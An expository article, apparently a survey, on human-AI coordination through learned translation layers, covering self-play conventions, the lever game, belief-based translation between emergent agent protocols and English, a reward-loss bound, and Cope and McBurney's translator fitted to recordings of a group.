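# Human-AI coordination through a learned translation layer

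## Why do agents trained with one another fail with people?

Human-AI coordination is the study of how people and automated agents carry out a shared task, such as playing a cooperative card game, passing a parcel, steering a robot arm, or getting two cars through a junction. Researchers often train agents with one another because this costs little and needs no volunteers. Agents trained this way can work very well together but poorly with a person. Much of the problem comes from signals and habits that the agents develop during training and that nobody else shares.

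One remedy keeps the trained agent unchanged and learns a separate component, called a translation layer or translator, that converts the agent's signals into ones a person understands and the person's signals into ones the agent can use. How the agents' private habits arise determines what this layer must correct.

### Games, policies and conventions

Researchers usually model a shared task as a cooperative game with partial information, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step, every player observes only part of the state of the world and chooses an action, which can be sending a message. All players then receive the same reward. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses a player's action based on what that player has observed. The *return*, $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$, is the expected total reward from a game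 between two players with policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$.

Researchers often use the card game Hanabi to test coordination. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and the team can score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. A player can use a hint to point out, say, every blue card in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, so players benefit from agreeing that a hint means more than it literally says.

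In *self-play*, an agent's partners are copies of itself: one training process controls both seats and adjusts both policies to make $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ as large as possible. The method has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. Those games are competitive, and competition forgives a wrong guess about the other player. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two tiny games. In the competitive one the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points; the person blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one the agent heads for a branch worth 8, on the assumption that the person will play their part. The person takes the other turning and both end up with 1. (Carroll and colleagues then tested the idea in a cooking game, Overcooked, where agents trained only with agents mostly did worse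 with people than an agent trained with a model of human play.)

A *convention*, such as driving on the left, is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partners share it. Self-play does not favour conventions that an outsider could guess, because the training partner always shares the agent's convention already. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention that no person would immediately understand.

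*Cross-play* exposes the problem by pairing agents from separate training runs. Given two pairs of policies, A and B, researchers have the first player from A play with the second player from B and measure the score $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2)$. They usually average this with the score from the opposite pairing, $J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)$. The drop from the self-play score to the cross-play score shows how much of the original success depended on conventions shared only by agents trained together.

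### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem to a one-move game. Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9. The nine have no labels that the players could use to single one out.

Self-play ends on one of the 1.0 levers and scores 1.0, the most that the game allows. Which of the nine it ends on is an accident of the training run. Now pair two agents from separate runs. They hold the same lever with probability 1/9, so their expected score is

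$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 1.0 + \tfrac{8}{9} \times 0 \approx 0.11.$$

One pair in nine gets a perfect score and the other eight score zero however often they play, which gives an average of 0.11. Longer training won't help, because each agent already has a perfect training score.

The same collapse occurs in Hanabi, a full-scale game. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the same standard self-play method but different network designs and random seeds. Agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner from their own training run and 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner read the hint as "play your second". The same researchers had 20 members of a board game club play with a published self-play agent. Those teams averaged 9.15 points and ran out of lives in 85% of games. That agent had scored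 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so good cross-play with similarly trained agents does not guarantee good play with people.

The gap persists with methods newer than those of 2020. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures for one kitchen in Overcooked V2, a newer cooking benchmark, where self-play agents earn 172 points with the partner they trained with and 36 with a separately trained one.

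### Conventions in timing and in language

A convention need not involve a signal; it can be a matter of timing. Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026), in *When Will You Hand It Over?*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a simulated giver, with both sides learning together. In two training runs the robot completed 95% and 90% of handovers with its own partner, but only 31% with scripted partners it had not trained with. The trained giver always started at once and had its hand fully out about a second later, and the robot learned to take the parcel while the hand was still moving. Delaying the familiar partner by one second, with nothing else changed, cut success from 95% to 6% in one run and from 87% to 34% in the other. Scripted givers are not people, but people also start when they are ready, regardless of when the robot expects them to.

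Two large language models can follow conflicting conventions even though both were trained on human text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tests for this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them so that Bob can look. The light works perfectly if both players use the same code, either "light on means cat" or "light on means dog". If each picks a code by coin flip, they average zero, whereas removing the wall guarantees 5. In one game Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat and GPT-5.2 guessed dog, and each model's written reasoning treated its own code as the normal one.

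Newer models were not reliably better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. But Chirra and colleagues found that the latest models coordinate well with unfamiliar partners when they can write their policies as code and test them, so the failure depends a good deal on how the model approaches the task.

### Four ways out of the lever game

*Translation* relabels the trained agent's choice without changing its network. Suppose the agent learned in self-play to pull lever 3, and somebody has observed that its partner pulls lever 7. A translator that turns "3" into "7" lets the pair score 1.0.

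*Human-aware training* starts from human data, here a record of which levers people pull. The agent should then learn to choose the lever with the largest product of payoff and popularity. In a hypothetical example, if 60% of people pull the leftmost lever, which pays 1.0, and 30% pull the odd one out, which pays 0.9, the leftmost lever earns 0.60 on average and the odd one 0.27. If the percentages were swapped, the odd one would earn more, 0.54 to 0.30. A lever's position is irrelevant in the abstract game, but people can see it, and the record of their choices reflects its influence.

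*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating on first meeting with a partner the agent has never trained with or observed, knowing only the rules of the game. Suppose two players score only if they choose the same lever out of ten, where nine levers are worth 1.0 and one is worth 0.9. Hu and colleagues recommend the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that strangers can tell apart from the rest, and it earns 0.9 if the partner reasons the same way. If all ten levers were worth 1.0, strangers could do no better than 0.1 on average. The recommendation depends on the partner's reasoning, however, and earns zero with an agent from self-play, which never ends on the 0.9 lever. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) observe in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained to suit many self-play agents would instead pick at random among the 1.0 levers.

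*Convention learning* needs more than one round, because the agent infers the partner's lever during play and then adopts it. The agent guesses a 1.0 lever in the first round, sees what the partner chose, and copies that choice from then on. If the partner sticks to one of the 1.0 levers, the average over $T$ rounds is $(\tfrac{1}{9} + T - 1)/T$, which exceeds the safe 0.9 from the ninth round. If both players copy each other at once, they keep swapping levers forever, so one of them has to keep the same lever or choose at random for a while.

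Translation and convention learning can use the same evidence, namely which lever the partner chose. A translator records what it learns in a separate map while the agent behind it keeps choosing lever 3, whereas a convention learner changes its own choice.

### What counts as a translation layer

The lever game understates the value of translation because the translator could just as well pull lever 7 itself. Keeping the old agent makes sense only if it has learned much more than its conventions. *Learning Translations* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) distinguishes "environment-level" skills, such as steering to a goal, which an agent can learn without ever observing its future partners, from the partners' way of communicating, which it must observe them to learn. Data about partners may be scarce, and a translator needs that data only to learn how they communicate.

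A translation layer is a learned component between an agent and a person that converts the signals or actions of one into those the other understands. The agent is *frozen*, so its trained parameters don't change while the layer learns. Many experiments use a second group of agents in place of the person. A description of a layer has to state what stays frozen, what the training changes, and which data the training uses.

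Cope and McBurney's method gives all three. They first train an agent in self-play, where it develops an *emergent protocol*, a system of messages whose meanings nobody assigned. With four messages for four meanings there are 24 such codes, all equally good, so a match with another group's code would be luck. They then freeze the agent and train two functions on recordings of the group it is to join. Each recording holds what the speaker observed, the message sent, what the listener observed, and what the listener did. When the agent speaks, it first produces a message $m'$ in its own protocol, and the outgoing translator turns that into the group's message:

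$$m = T_{\text{out}}(o, m').$$

When the agent receives a message $m$ from the group, the incoming translator converts it into a message in the agent's own protocol, $T_{\text{in}}(o, m)$, and the frozen agent acts on the result. Both translators take the agent's current observation $o$ as input along with the message.

This layer translates *messages*. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) described an earlier layer of this kind and already used the term "translation layer" for a link between people and trained agents. The agents in that paper exchange lists of real numbers, which the layer matches with short English phrases. Its data come from agents playing with agents and people playing with people, and include no examples of a number list paired with its English equivalent.

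Other layers convert *control inputs*. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) let a person steer a seven-jointed robot arm with a two-axis joystick. A decoder $\phi$, learned from demonstrations of the task, turns a two-number command $z$ and the current context $c$, such as the arm's position, into a full arm movement, $a = \phi(z, c)$. Another function, $z = f(u, c)$, maps the raw joystick input $u$ to the command, and is learned from what the particular user expects each direction to do. This system fits the definition only loosely, because the layer may control just an arm, with no trained policy to freeze.

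Learned layers for timing are harder to find. *SoulX-Duplug* (2026) presents one for spoken conversation, in which a trained module manages turn-taking while a separate language model writes the replies. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) lists it as attaching to a frozen model. Some similar methods adjust timing but are not learned. The *FreeSpeed* (2026) module speeds up a frozen robot policy while successive movements point the same way, and slows it towards its original pace when they diverge. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), a wrapper delays what an agent observes and does to match human reaction times, which makes the agent a more realistic training partner. Khoshnazar and colleagues addressed their handover problem by training the robot further instead of using a layer. The giver in this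 training waited for a random, hidden time, and success with unfamiliar partners rose to about 80%.

Translation layers differ in how much they can do beyond translating. A table that swaps ten lever numbers for ten others can only translate. Cope and McBurney's outgoing translator can do more because it receives the observation as well as the frozen agent's message. With enough capacity and data, it could ignore the message and work out what to send from the observation alone. It would then be a new policy for speaking, of the same kind that their comparison method produces. That method, behaviour cloning (supervised learning that copies recorded actions, which they call imitation learning), trains on the same pairs of observation and message. The incoming translator is more constrained because it can only output a message in the invented protocol, which the frozen agent still has to turn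 into movement. A simple check on any such layer would be to scramble the frozen agent's messages before they reach it; if the output barely changes, the layer has become the policy.

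## When is a translation correct, and what does it cost in play?

A translator's output can depend closely on the frozen agent's messages and still mislead a person about what those messages meant. To judge a translator, researchers need a definition of a correct translation and a way to work out how much an imperfect one hurts the team's play. Andreas and colleagues supplied both in 2017.

The main example is a game in which two cars have to reach their goals without colliding. The drivers can't see each other's cars, but they can exchange messages. Trained agents send vectors of 64 numbers. Those numbers might encode the car's coordinates at every step, or they might change only when the car enters or leaves the junction. Either strategy would avoid collisions, and an observer can't tell from the numbers which one the agents use.

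### Phrases from the same situation

Ordinary machine translation learns from paired sentences. A French phrase is a good translation of an English one if human translators often choose it.

The agents' emergent protocol has no paired sentences, so one substitute is to pair messages by situation. The researcher finds the situations in which the agent sends a vector $z$, looks at what people say in the same situations, and picks the phrase $z'$ with the highest probability $p(z' \mid z)$. Andreas and colleagues call this "direct" translation and use it as a baseline.

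Direct translation goes wrong when people and agents talk about different things. In slides for a talk on the paper, Andreas and colleagues show a formula for which people answer "not sure" or "dunno" where the agent answers "yes" or "no". Direct translation then renders "yes" as "not sure" because the two answers occur together. Similarly, on the road, if the agent sends the coordinates of its next move and most people in that position say "in the intersection", direct translation produces that phrase and loses the coordinates.

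### The same belief or the same action

In *semantic translation*, the listener should believe the same things about the speaker's situation as someone who understood the original message. In *pragmatic translation*, the listener should do what someone who understood the original would have done.

Andreas and colleagues separate the two with a game about shapes. The speaker sees a square, a hexagon or a circle, each equally often, and sends one word. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. One language has a name for every shape, and the other has only two words. Andreas (2018), in *Learning from Language*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same work, spells out the words and sizes:

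| Shape | Correct lever | Three-word language | Two-word language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | large | "square" | "few" |
| Hexagon | large | "hexagon" | "many" |
| Circle | small | "circle" | "many" |

Two speakers of the three-word language always succeed, but two speakers of the two-word language succeed at most two-thirds of the time, because "many" can mean either a large shape or a small one.

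Now a translator has to put "hexagon" into the two-word language. Semantic translation chooses "many" because it is true, though vague: the listener thinks the shape is equally likely to be a hexagon or a circle. Pragmatic translation chooses "few" because only that word guarantees a pull on the large lever, even though it makes the listener wrongly certain that the shape is a square.

If the listener pulls the small lever on hearing "many", semantic translation gets the square and the circle right but the hexagon wrong, for a score of 2/3. Using "few" for the hexagon gets all three right. But if the listener pulls the large lever on hearing "many", it will pull that lever for both words, and no translation can get the circle right. Pragmatic translation therefore requires knowing how the listener acts, while semantic translation requires knowing only how people use their words.

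Andreas and colleagues concede that pragmatic translation would be the natural choice if the only aim were to make people and agents cooperate as effectively as possible. They chose semantic translation because they also wanted users to form true beliefs about what an agent knows and how it works. The person who heard "few" pulls the right lever but will give the wrong answer if asked how many sides the shape has.

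Hüttebräucker, Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2024) give each kind of error its own score in *Pragmatic Goal-Oriented Communications under Semantic-Effectiveness Channel Errors*, a later paper on communication networks. They study a transmitter and a receiver that learned their languages separately. *Semantic mismatch* is the probability that a symbol falls outside the class that the receiver's own language would use for the same observation. *Effectiveness mismatch* is the average share of the achievable value that the receiver's actions lose, with value measured relative to the worst action. For the listener who pulls "small" on "many", translating the hexagon as "few" gives a semantic mismatch of 1/3 and an effectiveness mismatch of 0, while translating it as "many" swaps the two values.

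Hüttebräucker and colleagues note that misinterpretation need not hurt performance, but that lost performance always implies some misinterpretation. The second claim holds only if the receiver's language is good enough for the task. The two-word language isn't, so here even a faithful translation loses a third of the reward.

The case for caring about belief has become stronger since 2017. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of players who communicate by signals. The sender sees a state and sends a signal, the receiver picks an action, and both get the same reward. Neither sees what the other saw or did, or knows in advance which action suits which state. Every group learned to collect the full reward, but in some groups the sender would have responded to its own signal with a different action from the receiver's.

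This can happen with two players because Ann can use one code for messages to Ben while Ben uses another for messages to Ann. The codes don't have to agree until a third player has to read both. When a newcomer joined a group with such a misunderstanding, the players failed to coordinate with the newcomer, even though each phase of the experiment ran for 10,000 rounds. Groups of three who all played with one another from the start did develop shared meanings. These players are simple programs that keep tables of past rewards, so we can't infer much from the result about how often people would develop the same misunderstanding. But it does show that full reward with one partner is weak evidence of shared meaning, and a translator tuned to one user's rewards would have that kind of evidence.

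### Writing a belief as probabilities

To find semantic translations automatically, Andreas and colleagues need a formula for what a message leads a listener to believe. Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes, $x_b$ what the listener observes, and $z$ the message. The speaker's habits are a set of probabilities $p(z \mid x_a)$, one for each message in each situation. The listener wants to go the other way, from the message to the speaker's situation, and Bayes' rule does this:

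$$p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a, x_b)\, p(x_a \mid x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a', x_b)\, p(x_a' \mid x_b)}.$$

The speaker can't see $x_b$, so the message depends on $x_a$ alone and $p(z \mid x_a, x_b)$ reduces to $p(z \mid x_a)$. That gives the *belief distribution*:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a \mid x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} p(z \mid x_a')\, p(x_a' \mid x_b)}.$$

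(The 2017 paper prints $p(x_b \mid x_a)$ in place of $p(x_a \mid x_b)$, which gives the same answer only if all the speaker's situations are equally likely beforehand. Andreas uses the joint probability of $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the thesis, and that is equivalent to the formula here.)

In an example game, both players see magenta and violet, but only the speaker knows which colour is the target. If people call magenta "pink" 30% of the time and violet "pink" 10% of the time, a listener who hears "pink" should assign magenta a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If the violet were replaced with an olive green that nobody calls pink, the listener could be certain that the target was magenta.

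The formula works just as well for a vector of 64 numbers, because it requires only the probability that the agent sends that vector in each situation. Messages that otherwise have nothing in common can therefore be compared by the beliefs they produce.

Because the belief depends on the context, a comparison has to cover many contexts. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), a follow-up by Andreas and Klein, points out that any two speakers who always identify the right object agree perfectly in the original scene, whatever their messages mean. It therefore tests each message on other scenes from the same dataset and compares which objects the message would pick out there.

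### Measuring the distance between two beliefs

The standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \beta') = \sum_{x_a} \beta(x_a) \log \frac{\beta(x_a)}{\beta'(x_a)}.$$

The divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each situation, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the original belief $\beta$. It is zero when the two beliefs are identical. Suppose a listener who understands the agent's vector is 75% sure of magenta after receiving it. With natural logarithms, a phrase that leaves a person 70% sure has a divergence of 0.006, and one that leaves them 50% sure has a divergence of 0.13. A phrase that rules out magenta has an infinite divergence, as does any translation that excludes a situation the original left possible.

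The quality measure $q$ averages this divergence over contexts:

$$q(z, z') = \sum_{x_a, x_b} p(x_a, x_b \mid z, z')\; D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', x_b)\big),$$

where the weights satisfy

$$p(x_a, x_b \mid z, z') \propto p(x_a, x_b)\, p(z \mid x_a)\, p(z' \mid x_a).$$

A situation counts more when it is common, when the agent often sends $z$ in it, and when people often send $z'$ in it. The translation of $z$ is the phrase with the smallest $q(z, z')$. Translating from English into the agent's protocol uses the same search with the roles exchanged.

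In the shapes game, translating "hexagon" as "many" gives $q = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. For "few", $q$ is undefined because nobody calls a hexagon "few", so every weight in the average is zero. In practice, a learned model of human speech avoids this by giving every phrase at least a tiny probability in every situation. If people called a hexagon "few" one time in a thousand, $q$ for "few" would be about 6.9, so "many" would be clearly better.

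### Searching for the best phrase

Summing over every possible situation is impractical, so the algorithm samples them. For a given message $z$ and candidate phrase $z'$, the version in Andreas's thesis works like this:

1. Draw $n$ pairs $(x_a, x_b)$ from the game's own distribution. For each pair, keep the listener's view $x_b$ and draw an alternative situation $x_a'$ that the speaker might have been in, called a distractor.
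2. Give each pair the weight $p(z \mid x_a) \cdot p(z' \mid x_a)$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. For each pair, compute how strongly $z$ and $z'$ favour the true situation over the distractor, and take the KL divergence between those two beliefs.
4. Add up the divergences using the weights. The total is the estimate of $q(z, z')$.

The program repeats this for every phrase in a fixed inventory and returns the phrase with the lowest total. In an example from the talk, "going north" scores 0.5, "crossing the intersection" 2.3, "I'm done" 0.2 and "after you" 9.7, so the translation is "I'm done".

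The agent stays frozen while two small networks are trained to estimate $p(z \mid x_a)$, one for the agent and one for people. The agent's policy already contains such probabilities, but they also depend on its memory of earlier steps, so Andreas and colleagues trained a separate network to imitate the agent's messages from its current observation alone. They had also added random noise to the messages while the agents were learning, which helps because nearby vectors then get similar probabilities. They trained the human network on transcripts of the human games. The method also requires knowing how often each situation arises, which is easy in a game that a computer can generate but much harder in real driving.

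The translator can only return phrases in the inventory. For colours, the inventory contained single words that appeared at least five times in the data; for birds, the 50 most frequent two-word phrases; and for driving, every message people sent more than three times.

A subtler limitation is that the belief distribution depends on when the agent sends a message, not on what its usual partner does with it. Suppose an agent's vectors vary with its distance from the goal, but its partner learned to ignore this. A semantic translation would still report the distance truthfully, though it plays no part in how the agents coordinate. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that pass each other internal states instead of text. Researchers judge most of those systems by their task scores, while the paper's audit tests separately whether a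 message carries information and whether the receiver uses it. A translator meant to report only what matters in play would need a similar test, such as changing the message and watching how the partner responds.

### How much reward can a faithful translation lose?

The shapes game shows that semantic translation can cost reward. Andreas and colleagues prove a limit on the loss for a simple family of games. The speaker makes an observation and sends one message. The listener makes an observation of its own and takes one action. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the two observations and the action. The listener is *rational*, meaning that it picks the action with the highest expected reward given its belief:

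$$U(z, x_b) = \arg\max_u \sum_{x_a} p(x_a \mid x_b, z)\, r(x_a, x_b, u).$$

If $q$ is at most $D$ for the translations in use, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{reward with translation}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\,[\text{reward with a shared language}] - \sqrt{2D}.$$

The proof first turns KL divergence into a more convenient distance. Let $\delta$ be the *total variation distance* between the original belief and the translated one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that the KL divergence is at least $2\delta^2$. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so

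$$D \geq 2\,(\mathbb{E}\,\delta)^2, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\delta \leq \sqrt{D/2}.$$

Suppose a listener who understands the original message chooses action $u$, and one who reads the translation chooses $u'$. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from one listener's belief to the other's changes the expected reward of any fixed action by at most $\delta$. The expected reward of $u$ is therefore at most $\delta$ lower under the translated belief than under the original. Under the translated belief, the expected reward of $u'$ is at least as high as that of $u$, or the listener wouldn't have chosen it. Switching back to the original belief lowers the expected reward of $u'$ by at most another $\delta$. The listener with the translation therefore loses at most $2\delta$, and the average loss is at most $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$.

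With $D = 0.02$, the loss is at most $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. With $D = 0.5$, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because the reward can't fall by more than 1 anyway. Even a good translation may not be close enough to guarantee a small loss. The phrase that left a person 70% sure of magenta, where the original justified 75%, had a divergence of 0.006, which allows a loss of 0.11. To guarantee a loss of 0.05 or less, $D$ has to be 0.00125 or less. In the shapes game, $D$ is 0.69, so there is no guarantee, though the real loss is only a third.

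The printed proof also has a gap. The measure $q$ gives weight to contexts in which the agent would send $z$ *and* people would send $z'$, but every context in which the agent sends $z$ matters in play, whether or not people would send $z'$ there. The appendix starts with the weights from $q$ and later uses the plain frequency of each context, treating the two as interchangeable.

An invented example shows that this matters. Two road maps come up equally often, and both drivers know which one they are on. On each map the agent is about to enter the junction half of the time, and it sends $z$ in exactly those cases. On the first map people say "going" in exactly the same cases. On the second map they say it only one time in 10,000 when about to enter and one time in 100 when waiting. A listener on the second map who receives "going" is therefore 99% sure that the other car is waiting, so they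 enter the junction and crash. Nearly all the weight in $q$ falls on the first map, where the translation is perfect, so $q \approx 0.0005$, which would limit the loss to about 0.03. But the cars crash in a quarter of all rounds, even if every other message translates perfectly.

The repair is simple in theory. If $D$ limits the average divergence over the contexts in which the agent actually sends $z$, the proof of the $\sqrt{2D}$ bound works. In the example, that average is about 2.3, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

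The other assumptions are open to doubt too, and Andreas and colleagues present the result as a source of intuition about idealised games. They call their notion of rationality fairly weak, because the listener only has to do as well as possible with a given speaker. But to do that, the listener has to know how often people use each phrase in each situation and combine this correctly with what it can see, which real drivers do only roughly. The bound also covers only one message and one action, whereas driving takes many steps and a bad move changes every situation that follows.

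### Finding one strategy among several

People communicate in different ways. Suppose that in the driving game, nine people in ten describe where they are relative to the junction ("in the intersection"), one in ten gives coordinates, and the agent's vectors encode coordinates. Direct translation favours the relative descriptions because they are more common. The second proposition in *Translating Neuralese* gives the conditions under which belief-based translation finds the coordinates instead.

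The translator always picks phrases from the group that matches the agent's messages if three conditions hold: no two groups of people use the same phrase in the same situation, the phrases of one group match the agent's messages exactly ($q = 0$), and the phrases of every other group have $q$ above zero. As Andreas and colleagues say, this follows immediately from the definition, since the translator picks the phrase with the smallest $q$, and $q$ cannot be negative.

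A rare phrase can produce exactly the same belief as a common one. If only a tenth of the speakers use a phrase, its probability is ten times smaller in every situation. That factor of ten appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, so it cancels out.

The cancellation requires the group to make up the same share of speakers in every situation. If people tend to give coordinates only when they are lost, a listener who hears coordinates can also infer that the speaker is probably lost, so the match with the agent's message is no longer exact. Rare strategies also provide few examples to learn from. The driving data contain a little over 2,000 messages, and the inventory excludes any phrase that people sent three times or fewer, so a perfectly matching strategy could be unavailable. If no human strategy resembles the agent's, the translator returns the nearest phrase it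 has, however poor the match.

### Guessing colours, birds and road positions

Andreas and colleagues ran three tests of whether translated messages let a listener work out the speaker's situation. In two, the players see a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs, and the listener guesses which one the speaker means. In the third, the listener gets a message from the driving game and chooses between two possible states of the speaker's car. Random guessing scores 0.50 in all three.

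When people's messages go to the agent, the words come from human data and the agent's own network makes the guess. When the agent's messages go to people, the listener is a *human proxy*, a program that stands in for people in tests. This one is a simple regression model that scores how well the words in a message fit each option. Its choices matched real people's judgments 83% of the time for colours and 77% for both birds and driving.

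| Game | Speaker → listener | Random phrase | Direct | Belief-based | Listener's own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | agent → human proxy | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours | person → agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds | agent → human proxy | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds | person → agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving | agent → human proxy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
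| Driving | person → agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Belief-based translation wins in every row, but by very different margins. It does best when the agent speaks about colours or birds. For colours, the human proxy did slightly better with the agent's translated messages (0.86) than with messages from people (0.83). Andreas and colleagues take this to mean that the agent had learned to describe colours more effectively than the people in the dataset, and that translation preserved this advantage. The translations look sensible. The best phrases for one colour message were, in order of fit, "magenta", "hot" and "rose", and for another they were "olive", "puke" and "pea". For one bird message they were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", which suggests that the agent sorted birds by size and colour.

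The belief-based method helped much less when translating from English into the agent's protocol. For colours, it beat the direct method by only three points and stayed far below the perfect score that agents reach with each other. Part of that shortfall is probably because people's descriptions carry less information about the target than the agent's vectors do, and a translator can't recover the missing information.

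In the driving test, direct translation did worse than random phrases in both directions. This fits the concern about matching messages by situation, since driving involves many more things to talk about than choosing between two colours. Belief-based translation did slightly better than chance, covering about a quarter of the distance from 0.50 to the same-language score when the agent spoke and just under a third when a person did.

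The human proxy's scores warrant some caution. In the driving test, belief-based and direct translation differ by 12 points, while the proxy disagrees with real people in 23% of cases. The proxy and the translator's model of human speech also learned from the same human data. If both picked up the same quirks, the proxy would understand the translations better than a new person would.

### Driving with a recorded partner

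Andreas and colleagues then tested whether translated messages help an agent drive. They hired pairs of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine driving in thick fog with another car somewhere on the road. The players moved on an 8×8 grid with one of five road layouts, and at each step they could go forward or back, turn left or right, or wait. They could send messages of up to three words. The researchers collected 382 games and used 282 for training and 100 for testing.

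The program replayed one driver's moves and messages from a recorded game, while the agent controlled the other car and received the messages in translation. No person took part in the test, and the recorded driver couldn't react to anything the agent did or sent.

| Pair | Reward | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with a shared protocol | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| Two people | not reported | 0.77 |
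| Agent and recorded person, random translation | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| Agent and recorded person, direct translation | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Agent and recorded person, belief-based translation | 1.54 | 0.67 |

The reward is 1.93 with a shared protocol and 1.35 with random translation, a gap of 0.58. Belief-based translation raises the reward to 1.54, recovering 0.19 of the gap, or about a third. Direct translation recovers 0.14, or about a quarter. Direct translation therefore achieves most of the gain from belief-based translation, and matching beliefs adds 0.05.

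The completion rates show no difference between the two methods. The improvement over random translation, from 0.64 to 0.67, is small for a test set of this size. If each of the 100 held-out games counts once, the improvement is three games, and chance alone would move a rate near 0.67 by about five percentage points either way. An agent that received random messages still finished 64% of its games, so most of the driving didn't depend on the messages.

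The replay also makes "a third of the gap" hard to interpret. Two agents with a shared protocol can each slow down or change course in response to the other, but a recording can't. Some of the gap between 1.54 and 1.93 may therefore come from the unresponsive partner, and even a perfect translator couldn't have closed that part. The replay also protected the recorded driver from bad translations. A live person who received "proceed" at the wrong moment might have driven into the agent's car, and the experiment couldn't detect such failures. The driving scores test translation from English into the agent's protocol, while the evidence for the opposite direction consists of the human proxy's guesses.

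## Can an agent learn to translate by watching a group it will join?

Andreas and colleagues' translator relies on a model of how people in general use phrases. But an agent often has to work with one particular group, and recordings of that group may already exist. In 2024, Cope and McBurney fitted a translator to such recordings and measured how well the group played after the agent joined.

Cope and McBurney call the task a *cooperative language acquisition problem*. A group of players already works well together, using its own system of messages. A newcomer receives recordings of the group at work, then has to take the place of one member, and is tested in its first game with the group. It can practise beforehand in a simulation of the task but not with the group, because Cope and McBurney have in mind settings where a learner's mistakes would disrupt the group's work.

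Zero-shot coordination uses the same test but allows no data about the partners. Cope and McBurney consider this unnecessarily hard for many real situations. If someone gets hurt on a London street, passers-by who have never met can organise help because they all speak English. They could not have worked out English from the emergency itself.

### What the recordings have to teach

In each record, $o^s$ is the speaker's observation, $m$ the message, $o^r$ the observation of the listener, or receiver, and $a^r$ the listener's action. If the newcomer replaces member $k$, and $\Pi^{-k}$ stands for the remaining members, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected team reward:

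$$\pi_{\text{new}} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi, \Pi^{-k}).$$

The obvious method is behaviour cloning. One network learns from the pairs $(o^s, m)$ what to say in each situation. Another learns from $(o^r, m)$ and $a^r$ what to do on receiving a message. The newcomer then has to learn everything from the recordings, including how to steer. Skilled players mostly stay in situations that go well, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. A clone that makes one small error can end up in a situation that no recording covers, where it is likely to make another.

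Cope and McBurney's alternative, *emergent communication pretraining and translation learning*, learns steering through self-play and uses the recordings only to learn the messages. This can help only if the group's success depends on more than its messages, which they propose a way to check. They first block all messages and measure how far the team's reward falls. Then they restore the messages but hide each agent's private observations from the part of its network that picks movements, though not from the part that writes messages. If the reward falls again, the listeners were contributing some skill of their own. If it doesn't, they may have only been following instructions, although they may also have relied on information that every agent could see.

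### Fitting the two translators

Training starts with a second community, which has one agent for every seat in the target group and learns the task by self-play. Each agent's network has a part that writes messages, $\pi^c$, and a part that picks movements, $\pi^e$. A speaker can't earn reward until somebody understands its messages, and a listener can't learn to understand messages that carry no information. Cope and McBurney address this by passing the training signal back through the message, so speaker and listener improve together. They then freeze the agent that will take the vacant seat.

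Next, they go through the recordings and give the frozen agent each speaker's observation. The agent's response shows what it would have said in that situation:

$$m' = \pi^c(o^s).$$

Every recorded message $m$ now has a counterpart $m'$ in the frozen agent's own protocol. No person has to label anything.

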